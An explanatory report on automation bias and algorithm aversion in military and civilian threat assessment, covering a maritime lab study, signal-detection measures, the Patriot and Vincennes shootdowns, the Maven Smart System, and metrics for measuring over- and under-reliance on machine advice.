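# Automation bias in threat assessment: how operators and machine partners should handle disagreement

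## Rating threats with a machine partner

Threat assessment means judging whether an aircraft, vessel, person or message is likely to do harm. Air-defence crews, coastguards, security staff and network defenders all do this, many of them now with a machine partner, which is a robot, algorithm or AI system that gives its own rating of the threat. The operator is the person who makes or approves the assessment. When the two ratings differ, the operator has to decide how much weight to give the machine's, and people err by giving it too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even when contrary evidence is available. Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is good enough to use.

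### Sorting vessels without help

*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory task that shows how people rate threats before any machine joins them. Thirty-five people, most of them students, monitored a simulated stretch of sea. Each 12-minute scenario put 30 vessels on a map. Participants could see seven features of each vessel, such as whether its identification transponder was on, and a red square marked each suspicious feature. They counted the red squares. Up to two meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five to seven meant suspect. This rule gives all seven features the same cue weight, which is how strongly one piece of evidence moves a threat rating.

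The features changed one-third and two-thirds of the way through, so a vessel could become suspect after a participant had already dealt with it. Participants could see the rules during a training round, then worked from memory through three scenarios: one with damaged sensors, one with a blockade, and one with hostile vessels hidden among the ships of a search-and-rescue operation.

The study was a baseline that tested no AI. It was meant to check the task and collect human judgements for training a decision aid later.

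Participants classified about 81% of the vessels correctly, with a low of 77% in the blockade and a high of 85% in the search and rescue. The researchers dropped four low outliers from the 39 people they recruited, so an unselected group would probably have done a little worse. Participants tended to underrate threats. When they called a vessel suspect in the three main scenarios, they were right 93 to 96% of the time (their precision), but they found only 60 to 75% of the vessels that really were suspect (their recall). They classified most of the missed suspects as uncertain and few as friendly. When they misclassified uncertain vessels, they tended to call them friendly.

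Schulze and colleagues interpret this as a conservative strategy, in which people avoid the more serious label unless the evidence is strong. They may be right, but missing information would produce much the same pattern. A person who overlooks a red square counts too few, and one who doesn't recheck a vessel after its features have worsened leaves it in the milder class. Reluctance and missed information call for different remedies, and it takes a few measures to distinguish them.

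### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Suppose that "suspect" counts as calling a threat and that the other two classes count as harmless. The hit rate, H, is the share of real threats that the operator calls threats, which is the same thing as the recall figure above. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless contacts that the operator calls threats. The base rate, b, is the share of all contacts that are real threats. Precision depends on all of them:

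precision = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

In the sensor-damage scenario, the hit rate was 71% and the precision 95%. If we assume for illustration that ten of the 30 vessels were suspect, the false-alarm rate was 1.8%. If the same operator, with the same habits, worked in a shipping lane where one vessel in a hundred is a threat, precision would fall to 29%, and most alarms would concern harmless ships. Precision measured in an exercise full of threats is therefore too high an estimate for a sea where threats are rare. The ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate, called the likelihood ratio, stays the same as long as the vessels are of the same kind.

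The decision threshold is the amount of evidence at which an operator calls something a threat. The vessel task fixes it at five red squares. Participants rarely mistook a suspect for a friendly vessel, so a threshold of three would have caught nearly all the suspects, but it would also have flagged many uncertain vessels and would not have made anyone better at reading the display.

Signal detection theory, the standard statistical account of such decisions, keeps the threshold apart from sensitivity, meaning how well a person can tell threats from harmless contacts at all. If the evidence for both kinds of contact follows bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is

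d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve. An operator with 70% hits and 2% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.6. So does an operator with 90% hits and 10% false alarms. They discriminate equally well, and one of them simply asks for more evidence before raising the alarm. An operator with 70% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 1.8 and really is worse at the job.

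The right threshold depends on the base rate and on how serious each kind of mistake is. Boarding a harmless trawler is a nuisance, but a ship may be sunk if an armed one is missed. The machine also has a threshold, chosen by its designers or owner. An operator and a machine with the same evidence and the same sensitivity can therefore disagree about a vessel because their thresholds differ.

### What counts as relying too much

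Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a commission error as following an incorrect direction from the automation, and an omission error as failing to act because the automation gave no alert. In the vessel task, an operator makes a commission error by marking a ship with two red squares as suspect because the machine did. An operator makes an omission error by never reopening a ship that has since acquired five red squares, because no alarm sounded. Automation bias can occur even when the software is not sophisticated. Faulty accounting software at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, and managers kept believing the software despite substantial evidence that it was wrong.

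Accepting a machine's wrong answer is automation bias only if the operator had, or could easily have obtained, evidence that should have changed the decision. If a machine is right 95 times in 100 and the operator has nothing better to go on, following it every time is the best policy available, even though it produces five errors per hundred contacts. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, applied this condition in an aircraft-identification experiment with military cadets and civilians, counting automation bias only in the easier rounds, where respondents could check the machine's answer against a visual guide. Algorithm aversion is harder to identify. The researchers counted every rejection of correct advice as aversion, and they concede that this does not separate distrust of the machine from ordinary confidence in one's own first answer.

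Trust is also distinct from reliance. Trust is the operator's attitude that the machine will help in an uncertain situation where something is at stake, while reliance is what the operator does with the machine's rating. An officer with ninety seconds and no second sensor may follow a machine he distrusts, and another may praise the machine in a questionnaire and then check every rating by hand. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found in *Trusted Partners* that researchers measure trust through surveys, brain recordings, facial expressions and whether people take the system's advice, though taking advice is strictly a form of reliance. A common measure of reliance is the switch rate, which is how often operators change their first judgement after the machine disagrees.

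Trust calibration is the match between the operator's trust and what the machine can do in the situation at hand. A classifier that does well on a clear day and badly in haze deserves less trust in haze. Konaev and colleagues connect too little trust with disuse of capable systems and too much with over-reliance on limited ones. It may also matter whether the operator sees the machine as an instrument (the tool model) or as a partner with intentions (the teammate model). The US military's stated aim is the "trusted partner", though Konaev and colleagues judged in 2021 that existing systems were still largely tools.

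In a reasonable disagreement, the operator and the machine each have evidence and a defensible method. Neither has been inattentive, so telling the operator to pay closer attention would not settle it. This cannot happen in the vessel task, because both use the same seven features and the same counting rule, and differing ratings mean that somebody miscounted or looked at an old display. At sea, the machine may have a radar track while the operator has heard the captain on the radio. One may also put a heavy cue weight on a silent transponder because smugglers switch theirs off, while the other puts a light one on it because fishing crews do the same to hide a good catch.

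### Machine partners in service

Air defence has worked this way for decades. The US Navy's AEGIS and the US Army's Patriot both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors to them. They can identify a track from its location and speed and from its response to an electronic friend-or-foe query, and operators can hand over more or less of the job. The comparison by Kahn and colleagues in their 2024 brief comes down to four settings:

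| Division of work | AEGIS | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| The operator evaluates the track and assigns an identity | Manual Identification | Manual Identification |
| The machine assigns the identity (friend, unknown or hostile) | Identification Doctrine | Automatic Identification Mode |
| The machine picks out threatening targets and the operator engages them | Auto SM Doctrine | Semiautomatic Engagement Mode |
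| The machine fires on targets that meet set criteria unless the operator halts it | Auto-Special Doctrine | Automatic Engagement Mode |

Some of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in 2003 happened in the semiautomatic setting, where a person still has to act. AEGIS can also remove tracks that fit the criteria for clutter, such as weather, from the display. This keeps the display readable, but the crew cannot dispute the rating of a track they never see, so the settings themselves can lead to an omission error.

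The planned machine partner for the vessel task in maritime surveillance is Cognitive Shadow, software that learns a person's decision patterns from past judgements and recommends what that person would be expected to decide. A second model estimates how reliable each recommendation is. Schulze and colleagues intend to show participants a recommendation for each vessel and, in a later phase, a confidence value beside it. If the training judgements underrate suspects, the software is liable to underrate them too, and its agreement with the operator would then offer little reassurance. On systems already in use, Gulf Times' *The integration of AI in US military*, an opinion article, mentions American use of AI to identify and watch vessels in the Red Sea but does not describe how operators handled its ratings.

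Civilian versions are more modest. A security robot patrols a warehouse or car park with cameras and alerts a guard when it detects a person where nobody should be. Email filters score messages for signs of phishing, a fraud that tricks readers into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. They typically quarantine the worst messages, put a warning on doubtful ones and deliver the rest unmarked. A reader who assumes that an unmarked message is safe risks an omission error.

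### The Maven Smart System

The most prominent military example in 2026 is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to help analysts search drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the system now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy forces in one picture, helps identify targets, and gives commanders options for striking them. It therefore influences decisions earlier than a machine that only rates a contact the operator has already chosen to examine.

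Use of Maven is growing fast. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. An operator who doubts a Maven result may therefore have fewer separate systems to check it against. Maven's best-known performance figure concerns labour. Kahn and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. This figure measures efficiency, but not how many of the proposed targets were wrong.

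The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and officials' on-the-record statements about AI in that war have been fairly narrow. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools" and said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* points out that he named no system. In April he said that humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explicitly credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, in remarks reported by Harper. Cooper's assurances concern who has the authority to fire, not how much officers rely on the machine. To judge that reliance, one would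 want to know how many machine-proposed targets officers rejected and how often they were right to do so.

Press accounts make stronger claims on thinner sourcing. The Washington Post, citing unnamed people familiar with the programme, reported that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026), which relayed the report, said the Pentagon did not immediately respond to the newspaper. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval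 might not be enough to ensure control.

These worries are plausible at 340 targets a day, and some commanders partly share them. *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (AP, 2026) reports that the head of US Special Operations Command told troops to be "very careful" about how they employ AI. But Feldstein's remark is an expert's judgement, not a measured review time, and such claims have been wrong before. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on targets from Lavender, a system used in Gaza, were probably incorrect.

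The most serious allegation concerns a girls' elementary school in Minab, which a US missile strike destroyed on the first day of the war. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* reports 175 deaths, and O'Connor reports 156. According to a New York Times account relayed by TRT World, a preliminary inquiry found that officers had probably generated the coordinates from outdated intelligence: the school had been separate from the neighbouring military base since 2016, but databases still listed the site as an active target. Media reports have also blamed over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, and no official account has established what role AI played.

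If the preliminary account holds, automation bias may not be the right diagnosis. A machine and an officer who rely on the same outdated record will agree, so there will be no conflicting rating to warn anyone. Yet the building was painted blue and pink, with sports fields visible on the asphalt. If the reviewing officers had access to recent images but disregarded them because the system had listed the site, that would be a commission error.

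## Why operators defer to the machine, and when they refuse it

An officer may never open a recent satellite image that contradicts the system, because the system has already listed the site, or he may study the image and decide that the system is more likely to be right. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call it weak automation bias when the operator never consults the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when he knows of it and follows the machine anyway. Putting the image on the officer's screen would help only with the weak kind. Psychologists have offered two corresponding explanations for deference, that it saves effort and that operators trust the machine too much, and experiments support both.

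### Saving effort

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, who did much of the early research on pilots, defined automation bias in 1998 as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb. On this account, the pilot stops looking because he already has an answer and further checking takes work, even if he doesn't have a high opinion of the machine.

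In a simulator experiment published by Mosier and colleagues in 1992, pilots dealt with an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, although cockpit instruments contradicted it. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots followed this advice, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same error. The automated checklist therefore accounts for only the difference between the two groups.

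Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the role of effort more directly in 2000 by making some participants accountable for their work. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. The researchers traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance. They traced commission errors both to overlooked information and to participants' belief that the machine had better judgement than they did.

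### Attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey's model

Operators usually have more than one task. A coastguard operator, for example, may have to answer the radio while her machine partner rates vessels. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined the research on automation bias with older work on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than it requires. Their model describes a loop.

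1. She begins with some "complacency potential", a tendency to pay this particular machine less attention. It depends on the machine's reliability and on how much of the job it does, and also on her own attitude to technology.
2. The situation determines whether the tendency has any effect. On a quiet night she may check every rating, but on a busy one the radio competes for her attention.
3. She then samples the raw data less often, or looks at it without taking it in.
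4. Her picture of the sea goes out of date. While the machine is right, this does no visible harm, and the lack of harm teaches her that checking was unnecessary. Her complacency potential rises.
5. Eventually the machine fails, and she misses a vessel or acts on a wrong rating. If she discovers the failure, her trust drops and she monitors more closely, at least for a time.

The fourth step of the model explains how a conscientious operator can become careless without deciding to. An experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) supports the role the model gives to attention. People who monitored automated engine gauges while doing other tasks missed many of the automation's failures, but people who had only the gauges to watch did well.

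However, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's systematic review, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, found automation bias even in people doing only one task, such as looking for cancer in medical images or interpreting a computer-read heart trace. Removing the radio from the coastguard operator's desk might therefore help without solving the problem. The model is consistent with this result, but it would be consistent with nearly any result because it includes so many influences and doesn't specify how large any of them are. It is better for suggesting what to look for than for predicting how many errors a crew will make.

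Parasuraman and Manzey also found that bias tends to increase when the aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the operator's analysis, and when it doesn't show a confidence level for each case. A machine that marks a vessel "suspect" carries a greater risk of bias than one that shows the vessel's transponder is silent.

### Long runs of correct output

Lyell and Coiera also found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues, who quote the review in their 2026 study of cadets, infer that higher accuracy itself makes automation bias more likely. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the two kinds of automation also differed in consistency. Operators who have recently seen the machine do badly have a reason to keep checking it, and in the 1993 gauge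 experiment participants caught more failures when the automation's reliability alternated than when it stayed the same.

A more accurate machine can still reduce total errors, even if its operators catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose that one machine is wrong on ten contacts in a hundred and its operators catch seven of those errors, so three get through. A better machine is wrong on one contact in a hundred, but its operators trust its record and catch only one error in five. On average, 0.8 errors per hundred contacts get through. The second crew makes fewer mistakes, although it looks far worse if one measures only how it handles machine failures. However, its operators are unprepared for the failures that remain, which is serious if those are the most harmful ones.

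### Belief that machines are near perfect

People often expect a machine to do well before they have seen it do anything. When Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) asked participants to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would perform the same visual detection task, participants expected the automated aid to do better. Reputation can create this expectation, and good personal experience can strengthen it. In experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, people changed their threat judgements when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

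In the accountability experiment, Skitka and colleagues found only a weak relationship between believing in computers' superior judgement and making commission errors. In the same group's earlier work, this belief had strongly predicted compliance with wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues report Skitka's explanation that all the relevant information was easy to reach in the earlier work. When checking takes no effort, laziness cannot explain a failure to use the evidence, which leaves the operator's opinion of the machine as the explanation. Vigilance and effort matter more when the evidence is hard to obtain.

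Placing the contrary evidence beside the rating may show why a particular crew accepts wrong ratings. If the errors disappear, the old display made checking too much work. If operators still accept wrong ratings, their beliefs about the machine are the likelier cause.

### Shared responsibility and time pressure

Adding a second person does not by itself add an independent check. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that the crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation had not announced and to follow directives that other information contradicted. The crew members may have left the checking to each other or to the machine, or they may have read the same display in the same way and made the same errors. The accountability experiment suggests that it helps to make a person answerable for the accuracy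 of the decision.

Time pressure makes checking harder. Parasuraman and Manzey list it, along with workload, among the conditions that influence automation bias. But Jovchevski and colleagues argue that automation bias requires contrary evidence within the operator's reach, so accepting a rating that there was no time to verify doesn't count. They apply this argument to Lavender, on the disputed premise that analysts had only seconds per target. If a commander allows ten seconds for a check that takes two minutes, the schedule explains the resulting errors much more than the operator's psychology does.

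### Why experience alone does not protect

Experienced operators know more about aircraft and ships, but this only sometimes helps them catch more machine errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 mammography study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong suggestions from an AI system, though wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of experience. In Mosier's 1998 study of pilots, the experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors.

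The machine works on most days of an operator's career, so the operator gets practice in reading the display but very little in noticing when it is wrong. Each uneventful day reinforces the loop that Parasuraman and Manzey describe. People who know the technology well can also rely on it too much. Kahn and colleagues report in their 2024 brief that Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, admitted to driving past his exits while testing the company's Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls. They also cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system placed the same level of trust in other systems that might be less capable. An air-defence operator who moves to an older battery, or to a new software version with different weaknesses, could carry over trust in the same way.

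Instruction may do more than operational experience to help people judge a machine's advice. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, 236 West Point cadets with little operational experience were less prone to misjudge the machine's advice than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers think military education and teaching about AI contributed, but they cannot prove it because cadets differ from civilians in other ways and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

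### When following the machine is reasonable

All these mechanisms describe people who check less than they could. Checking every time is rarely necessary, so this is a fault only if they check less than they should. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection to the complacency research in 2000, arguing that one must work out how often an ideal operator would have checked before calling a real operator complacent.

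A rough test is that a check is worthwhile when

e × d × L > c

where e is the machine's error rate for this kind of contact, d is the chance that a check would expose an error, L is the harm avoided by correcting it, and c is the cost of checking. If the machine errs once in 200 ratings and a check exposes four errors out of five, an operator finds one error per 250 checks. At thirty seconds each, that is about two hours of checking for every error found. Someone sorting promotional emails can reasonably skip it. Before firing a missile at an aircraft, half a minute is cheap if it is available.

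That test has to be applied to each kind of contact, because a machine may outperform its operators on average and still be poor at telling a returning fighter from an incoming missile. Operators usually know the average at most, so they can follow a generally sensible policy in cases where it fails. Justifying deference therefore requires someone to collect accuracy figures for each type of contact. Without them, an operator who follows or overrules the machine is guessing whether it is more accurate than he is.

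### Why operators refuse good advice

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their participants chose whether to stake money on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform, and seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

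Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found a similar reaction in a task closer to threat assessment, searching for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. Participants initially considered the automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it err, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why an aid might go wrong. High expectations thus contribute to both failures, because a person who thinks a machine is nearly perfect follows it too readily at first and then treats an ordinary error as proof that it is broken.

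A single error should usually reduce an operator's trust in a machine very little. If a machine has been right on 190 of 200 contacts, its record is 95%, and one more error lowers it to 94.5%. A larger loss of trust makes sense if the error reveals a class of cases that the machine gets wrong, such as every small boat near a harbour wall. Operators may be inferring this when they see a machine fail at something easy. Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson (2006) found that failures on tasks people could easily do themselves were especially damaging to trust. The inference is often mistaken, because what is easy for people can be hard for machines. A classifier that mistakes a buoy for a boat may still be excellent at distinguishing one aircraft from another.

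Frequent false alarms also lead operators to refuse the machine. When real threats are rare, even a good machine produces mostly false alarms, as the precision formula implies, and a guard who has gone out to check forty alerts and found only stray cats becomes slow to answer the next one. This is partly a reasonable response to low precision, but it becomes aversion when the guard ignores alerts that are still worth checking. Comparing how operators respond to the machine's advice and to human advice would help show how many refusals come from ordinary self-confidence rather than aversion to the machine.

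### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the third day of the 2003 Iraq War, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. About a week and a half later, a Patriot battery shot down a US F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* (2015), the system had identified both jets as enemy missiles.

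According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the crew in the Tornado case saw a symbol on the screen indicating an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at the battery. They sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The system's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

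The crew had a classification and a silent transponder, which appeared to confirm each other. They were not really independent, because the system used the lack of a reply as one sign of a missile. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing the engineer Mary Cummings, report that operators in the Patriot incidents complied with the classification although they had noticed that some displays were wrong. This could look like strong automation bias, but knowing that a system makes mistakes is weaker contrary evidence than having a reason to doubt this particular track. A crew that believes a missile is a minute away may well fire even if it only partly trusts the classification.

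Patriot's default setting also encouraged crews to defer to the machine. Kahn and colleagues found that official Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave very little time for a decision. Critics said that training stressed "rote drills" over judgement, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews further reason to trust it. The Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and blamed a chain of human and machine failures. It also concluded that the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, Patriot's broad criteria for identifying enemy missiles were bound to match some of them.

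Accounts differ on what the operators did. Heather Roff, an academic who studies military technology, told Scientific American that a message warned the crew that the system would fire if they took no action, and they took none. But according to Kahn and colleagues, a person confirmed the engagement in the semiautomatic incidents. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) suggests that the two aircraft may have been fired on in different ways. In his account of the F/A-18, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready for what looked like a ballistic missile, and the battery, which was in automatic mode, fired. Readying a launcher without realising that it will then fire by itself is a misunderstanding of the settings, whereas confirming a wrong track is a commission error. More scepticism about the radar picture would not necessarily have prevented that misunderstanding.

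Automation bias therefore fairly describes part of what happened, but the organisation had chosen the default, the drills and the criteria. In the Tornado case especially, it had also given the crew little information that could have contradicted the machine.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Lauren Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AEGIS had worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but that the crew did not seem to recognise this. In a 2026 article, Kahn and different co-authors went further, saying that the crew "rejected" a correct identification and citing the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) gives almost the opposite account, in which the crew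 trusted the computer over the evidence and nobody was willing to challenge it.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) can be used to test both readings, because investigators compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Just over seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire, and Captain Will Rogers knew of the aircraft for about four of them.

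| | What the data showed | What the crew came to believe | Where the belief came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | A transponder code in Mode III; nothing that established the type | An Iranian F-14 fighter | One brief Mode II signal, associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet at impact | A rapid descent towards the ship | Spoken reports from a petty officer |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide civil air corridor, 3 or 4 miles off its centreline | A turn off the route into an attack position | A report by the captain's air-warfare adviser |

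The first row contradicts the claim that the crew rejected a correct identification, because AEGIS never identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever promised that AEGIS could tell one type of aircraft from another, and that the sensors gave no clear indication that the aircraft was not an F-14. The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner, but a military aircraft could transmit one too.

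The system had the aircraft's altitude right, but the crew's account contradicted it. The petty officer who coordinated track information kept announcing over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, when his own console would have shown it climbing. A medical team that examined the crew's behaviour suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, in which a person who is sure of what is happening misperceives data that do not fit. The air-warfare adviser could have checked the altitude on his own console but didn't, and he testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the men reporting to him. Rogers was occupied with the gunboats and relied on the adviser, and the large screen he was watching could not display altitude in real time.

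The adviser and the captain never looked at the machine's altitude reading, and the petty officer may have looked but failed to take it in. None of this resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues studied, in which people see a machine's advice and choose not to use it. *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, a Los Angeles Times report from the time, said the crew had misinterpreted the AEGIS data, which fits the petty officer better than it fits his superiors.

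Singer's version has a different weakness. The F-14 label was a human judgement, which a crew member announced and the crew then entered into the system. One officer did speak up, suggesting that the aircraft might be commercial. The crew still deferred to a machine to a limited extent, because early on they relied on an automated reading more than it deserved. The identification supervisor had aimed his friend-or-foe query at the area of Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft, and the query window did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals a long way that day, so the Mode II reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The reply never recurred, and the ship's main radar system held only the Mode III code, but the crew let the label stand.

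The officers then deferred mostly to other people. Each took the report of the man below him as established, and by the time it reached the captain, several watchstanders appeared to support it, though their beliefs may not have been independent. Rogers showed some skepticism, holding off when he had permission to engage at 20 miles because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions that would have supported the F-14 identification.

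The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably didn't settle the decision, because little time remained and many other signs seemed hostile. He also pointed out that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed in its initial category, "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Both officers were judging their own military, without the flight recorder or other evidence that only Iran could have supplied, so their conclusions should be treated with more caution than the tapes.

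Investigators used the AEGIS tapes to correct the Pentagon's first account. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had initially told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor. The crew's mistaken picture had passed up the chain of command and into his statement before investigators compared it with the tapes.

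## Testing whether operators rely on the machine too much

The Patriot and Vincennes inquiries examined fatal engagements. Such an inquiry can establish what one crew believed on one day, but not how often that crew would have followed other wrong ratings or rejected correct ones. Measuring that requires collecting many disagreements between operator and machine and recording who was right in each.

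### First judgement, advice, final judgement

Most researchers use a three-step test. The operator commits to a judgement about a contact, sees the machine's rating, and then keeps or reverses her judgement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this as a judge-advisor framework, with the person as the judge and the machine as the advisor.

If researchers don't record the operator's judgement before she sees the machine's rating, they can only count how often the two end up agreeing. Suppose an operator assesses 300 contacts and her final judgement matches the machine's on 276, or 92%. That rate doesn't by itself show deference. If she had already reached the machine's answer on 200 contacts before she saw its rating, only the other 100 are evidence of how she responds to being contradicted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that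 agreement doesn't show whether the person was right or how the advice affected her.

The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which she changed her answer to match the machine, here 76 out of 100. It leaves out the 200 contacts on which she and the machine agreed from the start. When the ratings are scores instead of labels, researchers often use the "weight of advice", which is how far the person moves toward the machine's score, as a share of the initial distance between the two scores. An operator who first scores a vessel at 40 out of 100, sees the machine's score of 80, and settles on 60 has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

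A switch rate of 76% would be far too high if the machine's answers were random and too low if they were always right. The rate alone therefore does not prove automation bias or good judgement, and someone must also check which switches were right.

### One hundred disagreements

Suppose investigators later establish what all 100 disputed vessels were. Each was either a threat or harmless, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement. The machine was right in 60 cases and the operator's first judgement was right in the other 40.

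| | Operator switches | Operator keeps her first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right (60) | 48, now correct | 12, still wrong |
| Machine wrong (40) | 28, now wrong | 12, still correct |

She followed good advice 80% of the time (48 of 60) and resisted bad advice 30% of the time (12 of 40). The advice helped her, because her final judgements were correct for 60 vessels and her first judgements for only 40. But the machine alone would also have identified 60 correctly. She caught 12 of its errors and rejected 12 of its correct ratings, so her review of these vessels added nothing to accuracy. An organisation might still want her there, for example because its rules require a person to approve an attack, but it couldn't claim that she made the identifications more reliable.

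Three operators with the same switch rate can end up with very different results:

| Good advice followed | Bad advice resisted | Switch rate | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 76% | 84 |
| 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 76% | 60 |
| 36 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76% | 36 |

An operator who ends with 84 correct adds value to the machine, but one who ends with 36 would have gotten more right by ignoring it.

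In general, if p is the share of disagreements in which the machine is right, G the rate of following good advice and R the rate of resisting bad advice, then

final accuracy in disagreements = pG + (1 − p)R

The operator improves on the machine only if the errors she catches outnumber the correct ratings she refuses:

(1 − p)R > p(1 − G)

It is hard for an operator to improve on a good machine's accuracy by overruling it. Suppose the machine is right in 90 out of 100 disagreements. If the operator rejects one in ten of its correct ratings, she gets nine cases wrong that the machine had right. She then has to catch nine of its ten wrong ratings to be as accurate as the machine alone.

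A low rate of resisting bad advice doesn't prove that an operator is careless, either. In this example, an operator who can't tell the machine's good ratings from its bad ones does best by switching every time, so she would resist no bad advice and still finish with 60. It is more useful to compare how often an operator switches when the machine is right with how often she switches when it is wrong. The operator in the first table switched in 80% of cases when the machine was right and in 70% when it was wrong, so she could tell good advice from bad, but only slightly. Whether she could have done better depends on what evidence she had.

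### The published measures

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), using measures from earlier work, calls the rate of following good advice "relative positive AI reliance" (RAIR) and the rate of resisting bad advice "relative positive self-reliance" (RSR). In the example, RAIR is 80% and RSR is 30%. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested people taking advice from language models, uses the same two rates but calls the first "relative LLM reliance". Over-reliance is 100% minus RSR, here the 70% of wrong ratings that the operator accepted. Under-reliance is 100% minus RAIR, here the 20% of right ratings that she rejected.

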